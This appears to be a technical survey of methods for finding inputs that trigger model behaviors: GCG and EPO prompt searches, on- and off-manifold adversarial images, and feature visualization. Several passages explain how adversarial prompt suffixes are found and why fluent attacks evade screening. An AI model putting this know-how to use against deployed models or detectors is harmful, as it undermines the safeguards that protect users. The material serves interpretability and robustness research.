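# Unconstrained and naturalness-constrained search for inputs that trigger model behaviors

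## What it means to search for a triggering input

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a probability for each category in its list, while a language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Nobody writes down the rules a trained network follows, and they are hard to recover from its parameters. Researchers therefore often choose a behavior, such as a wrong label or a harmful answer, or a part of the network, such as a single neuron, and search for a triggering input, which is an input that produces that behavior or activates that part.

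An unconstrained search can range over everything the network accepts, any pixels or any string of text, with no preference for inputs that look real. A naturalness-constrained search is restricted to, or biased towards, inputs that resemble real data, such as photographs, fluent sentences or prompts that somebody might type. The choice matters because real data fill so little of the input space. Among all possible pixel grids, realistic images occupy a thin region that researchers call the manifold of natural images. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) similarly describes fluent language as a small manifold among all possible prompts. No exact description of either region exists, so every constrained search relies on an approximation.

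### The score and the penalty

The searcher begins by picking a score f(x), a number that the network yields for each input x. It might be the activation of one neuron or the probability of the label "bell pepper". An unconstrained search looks for the input with the highest score:

x* = argmax f(x)

For images, the search usually uses the gradient, a list of derivatives with one entry per pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which f would rise if that value increased slightly. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a procedure that starts from a random image, computes the gradient, changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises f, and repeats until the score is high enough. Training uses the same calculus to change the network's parameters, which here stay fixed while the image changes. In the paper's example,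 the final image has a high "bell pepper" score but looks like colored static.

Text cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps, because language models read it as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains the standard workaround, which represents each token as a vector with a one in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. Looking up the token's internal representation is then the same as multiplying this vector by a matrix, which is an operation with a derivative. The gradient therefore estimates, for every position in the prompt and every token in the vocabulary, how swapping in that token would change the score. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used search of this kind, shortlists swaps by these estimates, runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the best, and repeats the process.

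A naturalness-constrained search can use the same machinery with a different objective:

x* = argmax [ f(x) − λ · H(x) ]

Here H(x) is the cross-entropy of x, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, and λ (lambda) is a number the searcher sets. Suppose only three inputs exist. A is gibberish with a high score, B is a slightly odd sentence, and C is an ordinary one.

| Input | f(x) | H(x) | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 4 |
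|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | **6.2** | −1 | −28 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | **2** | −10 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 | **−9** |

A wins whenever λ is below 0.4, B wins from 0.4 to 3, and C wins above 3. The network is the same throughout, but the winner depends on λ, which the searcher chooses. Thompson and colleagues found no reliable rule for choosing λ in advance, so their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), runs many values at once.

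Sweeping λ does not recover every reasonable compromise either. Consider a fourth input, D, with a score of 4 and a cross-entropy of 3.5. D has a higher score than C and is more predictable than B, but it does not win at any value of λ. It comes closest at λ = 3, where B and C both total −6 and D totals −6.5.

### Cross-entropy, perplexity and the likeliest text

To compute the cross-entropy of a text, run a language model over it and note the probability p that the model gave to each token before seeing it. Take −log p for each token and average:

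H(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)

Cross-entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Its exponential, perplexity, is easier to interpret. A cross-entropy of 4 nats per token is a perplexity of about 55, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 55 equally likely tokens. Input C above, at 3 nats, has a perplexity of about 20, and A, at 9 nats, has one of about 8,100. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token snippets of the Pile, a large collection of real text, and found an average of 3.7 nats with a standard deviation of 1.1. They count anything below 6 nats as plausibly within the range of real text, which comfortably includes B and C but excludes A.

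Lower cross-entropy usually means more natural text. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) asked five people to rate the fluency of 80 machine-edited sentences and found a rank correlation of 0.94 between the ratings and negative cross-entropy. Even so, the most probable text is not the most natural.

The classic demonstration is *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), in which GPT-2 Large, then a leading language model, continued thousands of web documents. One method was beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial continuations at each step to approximate the most probable text overall. Its output had a perplexity of 1.48 under the model, against 12.38 for the human text, but 28.94% of its passages ended in a repeating phrase, against 0.28% of the human ones. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely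 token at each step, ended that way in 73.66% of cases. The repetition continues because each repeat of a phrase raises the probability that the model gives to the next. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found the same pattern with a different measure, with 43% of word sequences repeated under greedy decoding and 0.5% in human text.

These are old models, and newer ones may loop less. But Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the gap comes from language itself. People avoid stating the obvious, so their text repeatedly shifts to less predictable words. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea quantitative. It hypothesizes that human-like text should carry about as much information as natural language does on average, and that text with much more or much less should read badly. The paper's quality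 ratings gave this preliminary support. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) likewise reports that in open-ended writing, quality rises with likelihood up to a point and then falls.

In a search with a cross-entropy penalty, a moderate λ steers the search away from gibberish. A very large λ steers it towards text that repeats the same phrase, or towards bland stock sentences, and neither is more typical of what people write than gibberish is.

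### Where a prior enters

A prior is whatever makes a search favor some inputs over others before the model's response is considered. The most visible prior is the penalty term, which can be interpreted probabilistically. Nguyen and colleagues treat the search as looking for an image that is probable both as an image and as an example of the chosen class, which means maximizing log p(x) and log p(class | x) together. Dropping log p(x) is equivalent to assuming that all images are equally likely. Unconstrained search therefore also has a prior, a flat one under which nearly all images are static.

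Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, make the same diagnosis for text. They tried to reconstruct a question from its answer, using 371 trivia items and a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and they attribute the gibberish that such searches return to the missing prior term. Their own results show that adding the term is a weak remedy by itself, because the search can fail to find natural text even when the objective favors it. When they added the term to GCG and started from random tokens, the search still returned mostly gibberish. When they started the same penalized search from a fluent question, which a second model had produced by working backwards from the answer, much of the output was about as fluent as real questions, though it elicited the answer somewhat less strongly.

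The choice of starting point also introduces a prior. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found that a model-written starting prompt led to higher activations than a random one in 62% of configurations. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), however, describes a GCG-style search for a suffix that makes a model reply in German, where starting from the words "Please answer in German" worked no better than starting from a row of x's on any of four models. On two of them, it did worse by one or two prompts in thirty. The row of x's already succeeded at least 87% of the time, which left little room for improvement, and swapping tokens one by one does nothing to keep a readable start readable.

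The edits that a search tries can also carry a prior, even an unintended one. Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG's gradient shortlist favors certain common tokens and undervalues others, mostly punctuation and formatting, that would have raised the score. Swapping one token at a time adds another bias. Thompson and colleagues note that when a word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone produces a broken word, so a search that penalizes disfluency may never reach the pair. Nando Tezoh and colleagues instead let a language model propose the edits, and they sample rather than maximize. Their procedure accepts or rejects each edit at random, with odds set so that over a long run it draws questions in proportion to their probability given the answer. Given what maximizing probability does to text, drawing a typical question is a sensible alternative to searching for the likeliest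 one. A language-model judge rated the sampled question the most plausible of four in 329 of the 371 cases, although the three rival methods had started from random tokens and the sampler had not.

The coordinates used to describe an input also affect what the search finds. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies (the Fourier basis) and takes gradient steps on the waves rather than on the pixels. This excludes no images and doesn't change which ones are best, but it changes the direction of steepest ascent, so the search ends at different local maxima and returns much less noise. A stronger version searches over the input codes of an image generator, a network that has learned to draw realistic pictures. This does restrict the search, because it can't reach images that the generator can't draw.

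Finally, the searcher can filter the results after the search. Graham and colleagues keep only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The upper limit removes gibberish, and the lower limit removes texts with very low values, which often come from repeating the same word. Most of the texts GCG finds on their feature-activation task fall outside this range.

### Two errors and three purposes

A search can fail by missing an input that matters or by returning one that misleads, and constraints trade these errors against each other. Olah and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum. At one end is unregularized search, whose results have little connection to how the network behaves in use. At the other end is looking through a dataset for the highest-scoring examples. These are all realistic, but a feature of the picture may merely accompany whatever the network responds to. Learned priors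 sit close to the dataset end, and Olah and colleagues note that it can be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. Nguyen and colleagues likewise caution that the more powerful the prior, the more easily a convincing picture can mislead. An unconstrained search can still miss inputs that matter, because it covers every input in principle but in practice stops at whichever local peak it reaches.

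Which inputs matter depends on the purpose of the search. Someone may want to explain a component, find failures that ordinary users will encounter, or find failures that an adversary could cause. The reasons Graham and colleagues give for preferring fluent inputs cover all three purposes. They say fluent inputs reveal more about the underlying mechanisms, are more likely to occur in deployment, and are harder to detect.

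The claim about mechanisms is the contested one. Cardoso and colleagues point out that a harmful answer can come about by many routes, some of them uninteresting, whereas a search on a single internal feature already specifies which part of the network must respond. They doubt that such a search needs a fluency constraint for its results to be meaningful. If they are right, input A in the table could be the most informative of the three, as long as a person can tell what in the gibberish the feature responds to.

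For an adversary, A is an attack that works. Attackers can enter any string, so A's strangeness matters to them only if a defender screens for strange text, which would give them a reason to prefer B. A defender whose search never considers A will not find that attack.

Ordinary use is harder to define. In *Eliciting Bad Contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) consider a model that behaves well in one context but would behave badly in a related one, and ask for a method that produces the bad context. The task is to "find a string" that gives a bad result, and a candidate is easy to check by running the model on it. But a reader of the post objected that enough optimization can make any language model say almost anything, so the existence of a bad string shows very little. Irving, Bloom and Korbak had partly anticipated this objection, and they think there is a sensible notion of a bad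 context that is not a jailbreak (an input built to defeat a model's safety training), though they concede that defining it is subtle. Another commenter said that what matters is whether the model would behave badly on inputs that nobody chose in order to break it.

Fluency is only a rough measure of how often an input turns up. Models receive misspelled, half-finished requests every day, but may never receive a polished sentence about an improbable situation, even if it has low cross-entropy.

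## Image classifiers attacked on and off the manifold of natural images

Researchers have run both unconstrained and naturalness-constrained searches on the same image classifiers, starting from the same pictures, to find inputs that the classifiers mislabel. An adversarial example is an input that a classifier mislabels but a person would still label correctly. Definitions differ in what the searcher may change.

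### Three searches for a wrong label

An ordinary adversarial example starts from a correctly classified image x with label y and adds a small change δ to the pixels. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, write the search as

max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier and L is its loss, which grows as the output moves away from the right label. The condition caps the change to any pixel value at ε. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the result back within the cap after each one. The cap keeps the search near a real image but does not favor changes that look natural.

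An on-manifold adversarial example requires a generative model. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, the latent code z, and a decoder turns codes back into images. The searcher changes the code instead of the pixels:

max over ζ of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

The perturbed code belongs to the generative model, whereas latent adversarial training perturbs the classifier's own activations. A small change to the code may turn a 5 into a real 6, in which case the classifier should change its answer. Stutz and colleagues therefore require that the original label y remain the most probable one under the true data distribution. Nobody can compute that probability, so they train a separate encoder and decoder for each class and assume that every image the "5" decoder generates is a 5.

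Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, drop the starting image altogether. If O is the set of images that look realistic to people and o(x) is the label people would give, the unrestricted adversarial examples are

{ x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

This covers any realistic image that people and the classifier label differently. Ordinary adversarial examples are those within ε of a correctly classified test image.

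### Where the pixel search goes

To test whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold is known exactly. A program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifts, shears, scales and rotates them. For each adversarial example, they looked for the nearest image the program could have drawn with the same letter and font. It was almost always the original test image, which means the adversarial change was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbors.

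*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that training first pulls the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes, very close to the image manifold. Training then bends the boundary into shallow dimples so that it passes each training image on the correct side. In this model, a tiny step off the manifold is enough to cross the boundary.

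They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained to reproduce images. They slightly changed each number in an image's latent code, decoded the results, and treated the directions in which the image changed as the local manifold. They then ran PGD without constraints, with each step projected onto these directions, and with these directions removed from each step. Compared with the unconstrained attack, the average distance to a wrong label was only 1% to 3% larger off the manifold, but several times as large on it.

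| Dataset | Manifold directions / all directions | On-manifold distance ÷ free distance | Ratio expected by chance, √(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 16 / 784 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny color photographs) | 128 / 3,072 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 3,584 / 150,528 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The last column shows how much of this the number of dimensions explains. Suppose the classifier's score is linear near the image and its gradient points in a random direction. A search confined to k of n dimensions can use only about √(k/n) of the gradient's length, so it has to travel about √(n/k) times as far as a free search. Only CIFAR-10 exceeds that figure. Shamir and colleagues use the same baseline for a related measurement, the ratio of an ordinary perturbation's length to that of its on-manifold part, and again only CIFAR-10 exceeds it. A free search leaves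 the manifold mainly because nearly all directions lead off it.

Without the cap on distance, the search rarely returns anything recognizable. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images looked like noise and varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real images of a class varied along about 10 by the same measure. Recognizable images appeared only with the networks most resistant to adversarial examples, and only for a few classes, including horses, dogs and deer.

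A set that fills so much of the space must pass close to every photograph. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, reported results consistent with this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They searched for the decision boundary in up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions from each image, and the distance to it grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. This counts against the early idea that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated pockets.

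### What the latent search finds

Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold examples were significantly harder to obtain than ordinary ones but much easier to interpret. The on-manifold changes removed the tail of a handwritten 8 from EMNIST and the collar of a pullover from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Ordinary changes to similar pictures looked like random noise.

Shamir and colleagues saw the same contrast. Their on-manifold search turned a 7 into a 9 by adding a loop at the top, and a plane into a bird by recoloring it and shortening its wings. The off-manifold search produced faint noise around the object. They had trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, so the bird-like features must have come from the classifier, not the autoencoder's training images. On ImageNet, however, even the on-manifold changes were too small to see without amplification.

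Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold examples are generalization errors. Such an image has a non-zero probability under the data distribution, so it could have appeared in the test set. If so, the latent search should succeed less often against classifiers that make fewer test errors. The researchers trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, and the latent search's success rate did fall as test error fell. The success rate of the pixel search barely changed, except in networks trained on adversarial examples. Adding on-manifold examples to the training data also improved test accuracy on FONTS, especially when there were few training images.

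This is good evidence that the two searches find different kinds of failure, but weaker evidence of how often the on-manifold failures occur, because the search picks the worst case in each neighborhood and inputs on the manifold can be rare. A letter at an awkward angle in an unusual font lies on the manifold even if it almost never occurs.

### A result that points the other way

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. They ran PGD on pixels and on the latent codes of generative models, then measured how many test images the classifier still got right, with fewer meaning a stronger attack.

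| Dataset | Standard training: pixel attack | Standard training: latent attack | Trained against pixel attack: pixel attack | Trained against pixel attack: latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.9% | 10.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.0% | 0.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Against networks with standard training, the latent attack is stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. It is much stronger against networks trained on pixel attacks alone. Conversely, an MNIST network trained against latent attacks kept 96.8% accuracy under them but only 2.1% under pixel attacks. A defender who uses only one of the two searches will miss most of the failures the other finds.

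The distance measures also differ. On CIFAR-10 the pixel attack could change each value by up to 8/255, while the latent attack could change the generator's code by up to 0.1, and these two units can't be converted into each other. Xiao and colleagues set the latent limit by the quality of the generated images, and they note that the resulting image can be far from the original. Shamir and colleagues measured how far a search must move to reach an error, so a latent attack that moves further and succeeds more often doesn't contradict them.

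A second experiment by Xiao and colleagues removes this problem by limiting both attacks to the same pixel distance. They ranked directions in pixel space by how much the training images vary along them, and treated the top directions as on the manifold and the bottom ones as off it. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell to 12% under an attack confined to the top 500 directions, 22% under one confined to the bottom 500, and 5.3% under one that could use all 3,072.

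Here the on-manifold and off-manifold directions are equal in number, whereas Shamir and colleagues compared 128 on-manifold directions with the remaining 2,944. A single on-manifold direction can be more damaging than a single off-manifold one, and a free search will still end up off the manifold because off-manifold directions are so numerous. The MNIST and ImageNet rows of the earlier table fit this reading, since their on-manifold errors were closer than chance would predict. CIFAR-10 fits less well, but the two teams also used quite different stand-ins for the manifold on that dataset.

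### Whose manifold it is

FONTS is the only one of these datasets whose manifold is known. For the others, Stutz and colleagues trained VAE-GANs, which combine an autoencoder with a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The results were worst on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that they shrank to 56 by 48 pixels and classified as male or female. Most of the "on-manifold" faces were not very realistic, and training on them helped less. The search was limited to images the generator could produce, but some of those were not plausible photographs.

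*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) distinguishes the data manifold from the generator manifold and says only that the second is "hopefully similar" to the first. The gap was measurable in experiments by Shamir and colleagues, where an autoencoder's copies of CIFAR-10 images lay 7.9 units from the originals on average, while an unconstrained attack needed a change of only about 0.3 to flip the label. They applied the autoencoder's directions to the original image, which helps, but those directions still come from a point much further from the original than the adversarial example is.

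*Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025), a paper on image generation, defines the manifold as every point whose probability density exceeds a chosen threshold, so raising the threshold shrinks the manifold. *GeoDetect* (2026) studies the internal representations of models that link images and text, and finds that adversarial inputs shift these representations towards directions that are rare in clean data. This supports the off-manifold account, though for a manifold of representations instead of pixels.

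The generator also supplies the label, so Song and colleagues asked people to check it. They attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defenses, which mathematically guarantee that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel succeed at most 35.0% of the time on one classifier and 5.8% on the other. They generated 1,000 images per digit that the classifier got wrong, and showed each image to five workers. A majority saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. These results don't contradict the guarantees, which don't cover images generated from scratch. For the digit 1, however, the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%. About half of those images were not convincing 1s, but an experimenter who trusted the generator's labels would have counted them all as successful attacks.

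### Diffusion models as the generator

Much better generators have since replaced the VAE-GAN, including diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), DiffAttack was the first attack to use one. It converts a photograph back into a noisy latent code and adjusts the code to raise the classifier's loss. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) limits the change to the latent code, much as Stutz and colleagues did, and causes a standard ImageNet classifier to misclassify most of its images.

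Using a better generator doesn't guarantee that the failures found will look more natural. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) show in *NatADiff* that when diffusion is steered only by the classifier's gradient, the result differs from the image the model would have generated anyway by little more than an ordinary pixel perturbation. Their explanation is that the diffusion model pulls the image towards the manifold while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest misclassification, and the easiest compromise is an adversarial example just off the manifold.

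NatADiff, the method developed by Collins and colleagues, averages the classifier's response over several transformed copies of the image, which weakens fragile pixel patterns. It also steers the diffusion model towards a prompt that names both the true class and the wrong one. Collins and colleagues thus assume that natural errors happen because the picture contains features of the wrong class. The images transfer well to other classifiers. When the team attacked a ResNet-50, ordinary PGD examples fooled eight other networks 4% to 12% of the time, hardly more than clean photographs did. Images from the best-transferring version of NatADiff fooled them 45% to 72% of the time.

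Some of that success may not reflect natural failures. The rate counts any image that a network doesn't assign to the requested class, including images that depict the class poorly, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that visual artifacts inflated one set of results. They compared their images with ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong. In the ResNet-50 attack, the version that transferred best produced images slightly less similar to these photographs than plain classifier steering did. A version with randomly chosen wrong classes produced more similar images but transferred less well.

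*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of a diffusion model's decoder and points out that this limits it to smooth, spatially coherent changes. Such a search is unlikely to find a failure that depends on fine texture, even if real photographs contain that texture.

People can often tell that attacked images have been altered. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 participants rate real and attacked images on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". An attack passed if its average rating came within 0.2 points of the average for real images. Three color-altering attacks and three diffusion-based attacks, including DiffAttack, all failed. Fazlija and colleagues judge naturalness against the source dataset, so the low resolution and odd lighting of old ImageNet photographs count as natural.

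*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) searches over a diffusion model's starting noise for images that detectors of AI-generated images misclassify. The generator's manifold is by definition the right one for this task, because every image the search returns is a genuine output of the model that the detector should have caught.

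## Feature visualization in image networks

In feature visualization, researchers build an image that strongly activates one chosen part of a network, then infer from the image what that part detects. The search is much the same as the one attackers use to find an image that a network gets wrong. The chosen part, or unit, may be a single neuron, a channel (one pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image) or the output for one class.

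Collecting the real photographs that activate the unit most would be simpler, but a photograph may not show which of its contents the unit responds to. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, give the example of a neuron that responds to a picture of a lawn mower on grass. The neuron could be responding to the mower, the grass or both. A search that builds its own image can leave out whatever the unit ignores. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a case where researchers searched for images that a captioning network would describe as "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

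### Climbing an activation

The basic search, called activation maximization, is the gradient procedure that produced the "bell pepper" static. If a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, each step is

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x(t)

where ε sets the size of the step. For a class output, the searcher must also choose between the class's probability and the raw score from which the network computes it. *Feature Visualization* reports better pictures from the raw score, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to push down the competing classes. The raw score has a drawback of its own. An image that maximizes the score for "hartebeest" will probably also activate "impala", a similar antelope, so it may not show what is distinctive about the hartebeest unit.

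The static that unconstrained searches produce is high-frequency noise, meaning patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. *Feature Visualization* traces part of this noise to the network's architecture, although its cause is not fully understood. Many layers skip positions or merge neighboring values, and a gradient passing back through them picks up a checkerboard pattern, which each step of the search adds to the image. The search also changes each pixel separately, so nothing coordinates distant parts of the image. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects in photographs appears, but the noise dominates.

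The search hasn't malfunctioned, since the unit really does respond strongly to these images. They are close relatives of adversarial examples.

### Hand-made priors

The mildest remedies discourage particular kinds of unnatural image.

| Remedy | Change to the search | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | x(t+1) = (1 − λ) · x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x(t) | Pixel values stay near the average |
| Total variation | Subtract λ · Σ ‖x(p) − x(q)‖, summed over neighboring pixels p and q | Neighboring pixels are similar |
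| Blur | x(t+1) = blur(x(t)) + ε · ∂a/∂x(t) | Fine detail matters little |
| Jitter, rotation, scaling | Maximize the average of a(τ(x)) over random transformations τ | The response survives small shifts, turns and changes of size |

The L2 penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centered on the average image, under which a featureless picture is the most probable. Total variation and blur both suppress high frequencies, which weakens real edges as well as noise. Random transformations suppress patterns that activate the unit only when every pixel is exactly in place, because these patterns lose their effect when the image moves slightly. These methods are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations to visualize features found by a sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's activations as a few active components that are often easier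 to interpret.

All these priors mainly constrain small neighborhoods of pixels, so a visualization of "bell pepper" may contain several pieces of pepper scattered across the image. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives two possible explanations. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin, or it may have learned what a whole pepper looks like, but the pixel-by-pixel search fails to produce one. The image alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

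### Searching through a generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the hand-made rules with a search over the codes of an image generator G, where each code h is a list of 4,096 numbers:

h* = argmax [ a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖ ]

The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the internal activations of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. The team set λ to 0.005 and kept each number in the code within a range based on real photographs. The method thus assumes that the generator can produce what the unit responds to, and that the right code resembles the code of a photograph.

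The generator produced whole, nearly realistic objects, which the team took as evidence that CaffeNet had learned global structure after all. But they had chosen λ, the step size and the number of steps by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was, so choosing settings by appearance added a bias separate from the generator's.

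The generator produced its best pictures when the network under study was CaffeNet itself, and worse ones for GoogLeNet and ResNet, which have different architectures. Those networks are also deeper, which may have made them harder to search. A blurrier picture therefore doesn't show that a network has learned less coherent features.

### Fixing the frequencies

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tried to make readable pictures without a generator. They started from the Fourier method of *Feature Visualization*, which adjusts the waves that make up an image instead of its pixels. On a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network that processes an image as a series of patches, this method produced images with far more energy in high frequencies than real photographs have, even with a dozen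 or so random transformations.

Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. The new method, MACO, fixes all the magnitudes and searches only over the phases:

φ* = argmax E[ a( τ( F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)) ) ) ], where r is the average of |F(x)| over ImageNet photographs

F is the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ its inverse, which turns waves back into pixels. E is the average over random changes τ, which consist of cropping and added noise. The method relies on psychological experiments showing that people recognize objects mainly by phase. It optimizes half as many numbers and has no penalty weight to choose.

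MACO makes only one statistic of the image natural, its Fourier magnitudes, and leaves the rest to the search. Fel and colleagues therefore overstate the constraint's effect when they say it keeps the results in the space of natural images. Combining these magnitudes with random phases produces a cloudy blur that satisfies the constraint perfectly, while hardly any real photograph satisfies it, because the magnitudes must exactly match the average.

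MACO improved the images. Six other classifiers assigned them to the intended class 48% to 97% of the time, depending on the networks involved, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier method's images. But when Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT, a variant of the vision transformer, they found that greater realism came with lower activation.

| Version | Distance from real images of the class | Class score |
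|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 571.7 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency mask | 617.9 | 5.05 |
| Also without cropping | 680.1 | 8.18 |
| Also without added noise | 707.3 | 11.7 |

The transparency mask fades out areas that the search barely changed. The last version activates the class output more than twice as strongly as full MACO and looks the least like the class.

### What came from the network

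Fel and colleagues argue that when a generator serves as the prior, it is impossible to tell what in an image came from the network and what came from the generator. For example, whole objects appeared when Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues switched to a generator. CaffeNet may encode whole peppers, or the generator may have assembled a whole pepper around a few local cues.

The problem extends to simpler priors, since a penalty R(x) with weight λ acts like a prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)). Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that the final image depends on both what activates the unit and what lowers the penalty, so a smooth image may reflect only a penalty on roughness. They also generated images that activated one internal feature while optimizing for a match to a fixed text description. Across four images, the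 feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the match to the text rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed visibly. Since the activation was about equal for all four, it could not have determined which of them the search returned.

Offert (2017) argues in *"I know it when I see it"* that images made without regularization are meaningless to people, so legibility depends on what Offert calls a pre-interpretation, in which the searcher expresses the network's internal state in terms of natural images. Some internal states may have no equivalent that people would recognize. Offert discusses images that Gabriel Goh made with the generator method for open_nsfw, Yahoo's classifier of images unsuitable for work. The images the classifier rated least pornographic showed hills and streams, and Goh inferred that the developers had probably used such scenes as negative examples in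 training. That is plausible, but a generator trained on photographs might have supplied some of the scenery. Offert advises looking at many images rather than single ones.

Nguyen and colleagues defend regularization in their survey. They grant that strong responses to noise matter for security, but argue that an image nobody can interpret does little to explain a unit's purpose. This is a good reason to use some prior, though it doesn't show that a readable picture is accurate.

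A better defense is to run a control. The survey describes a CaffeNet trained on photographs with swapped color channels, whose units were then visualized through a generator. The resulting images had the swapped colors, so the colors reflected the network under study and not just the generator's bias toward normal photographs. The same generator could also produce blurry and cut-up images, so it did not force everything to look realistic. Each control tests only one property, so correct colors don't show that the shapes also came from the network.

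### One peak among several

Even an accurate picture of the input that most strongly activates a unit may leave out other kinds of input that activate it. A "grocery store" output should respond to both a storefront and rows of fruit, but searches that start from different random images often end at similar pictures. A search may also blend several kinds of input into one picture, for example by giving parts of a single pepper different colors.

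Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used real photographs to separate the different kinds of image that a single unit responds to. They took the roughly 1,300 training images of a class, recorded CaffeNet's internal activations for each, reduced these to two dimensions and grouped the images into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest its center and used the blurry result as the starting point for activation maximization. The images generated for the "grocery store" unit showed produce, a scene with a cashier and a storefront seen from the parking lot, while those for "movie theater" showed rows of seats and the outside of the building. CaffeNet labeled some of the "grocery store" images more confidently as "custard apple" or "fig".

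A facet missing from the starting photographs has no cluster, so the method will probably not find it. *Feature Visualization* instead builds several images at once and adds a reward for differences between them. For one unit, a single visualization with both eyes visible suggested that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. The varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that it responds to fur texture. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose surface resembled fur. The reward can also introduce irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, because they make the images differ.

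### Photographs as the rival

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a network will do. Participants saw reference images that strongly or weakly activated a channel of Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either visualizations made with the method from *Feature Visualization* or real photographs.

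| References shown | With visualizations | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak examples, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak examples, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong example, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

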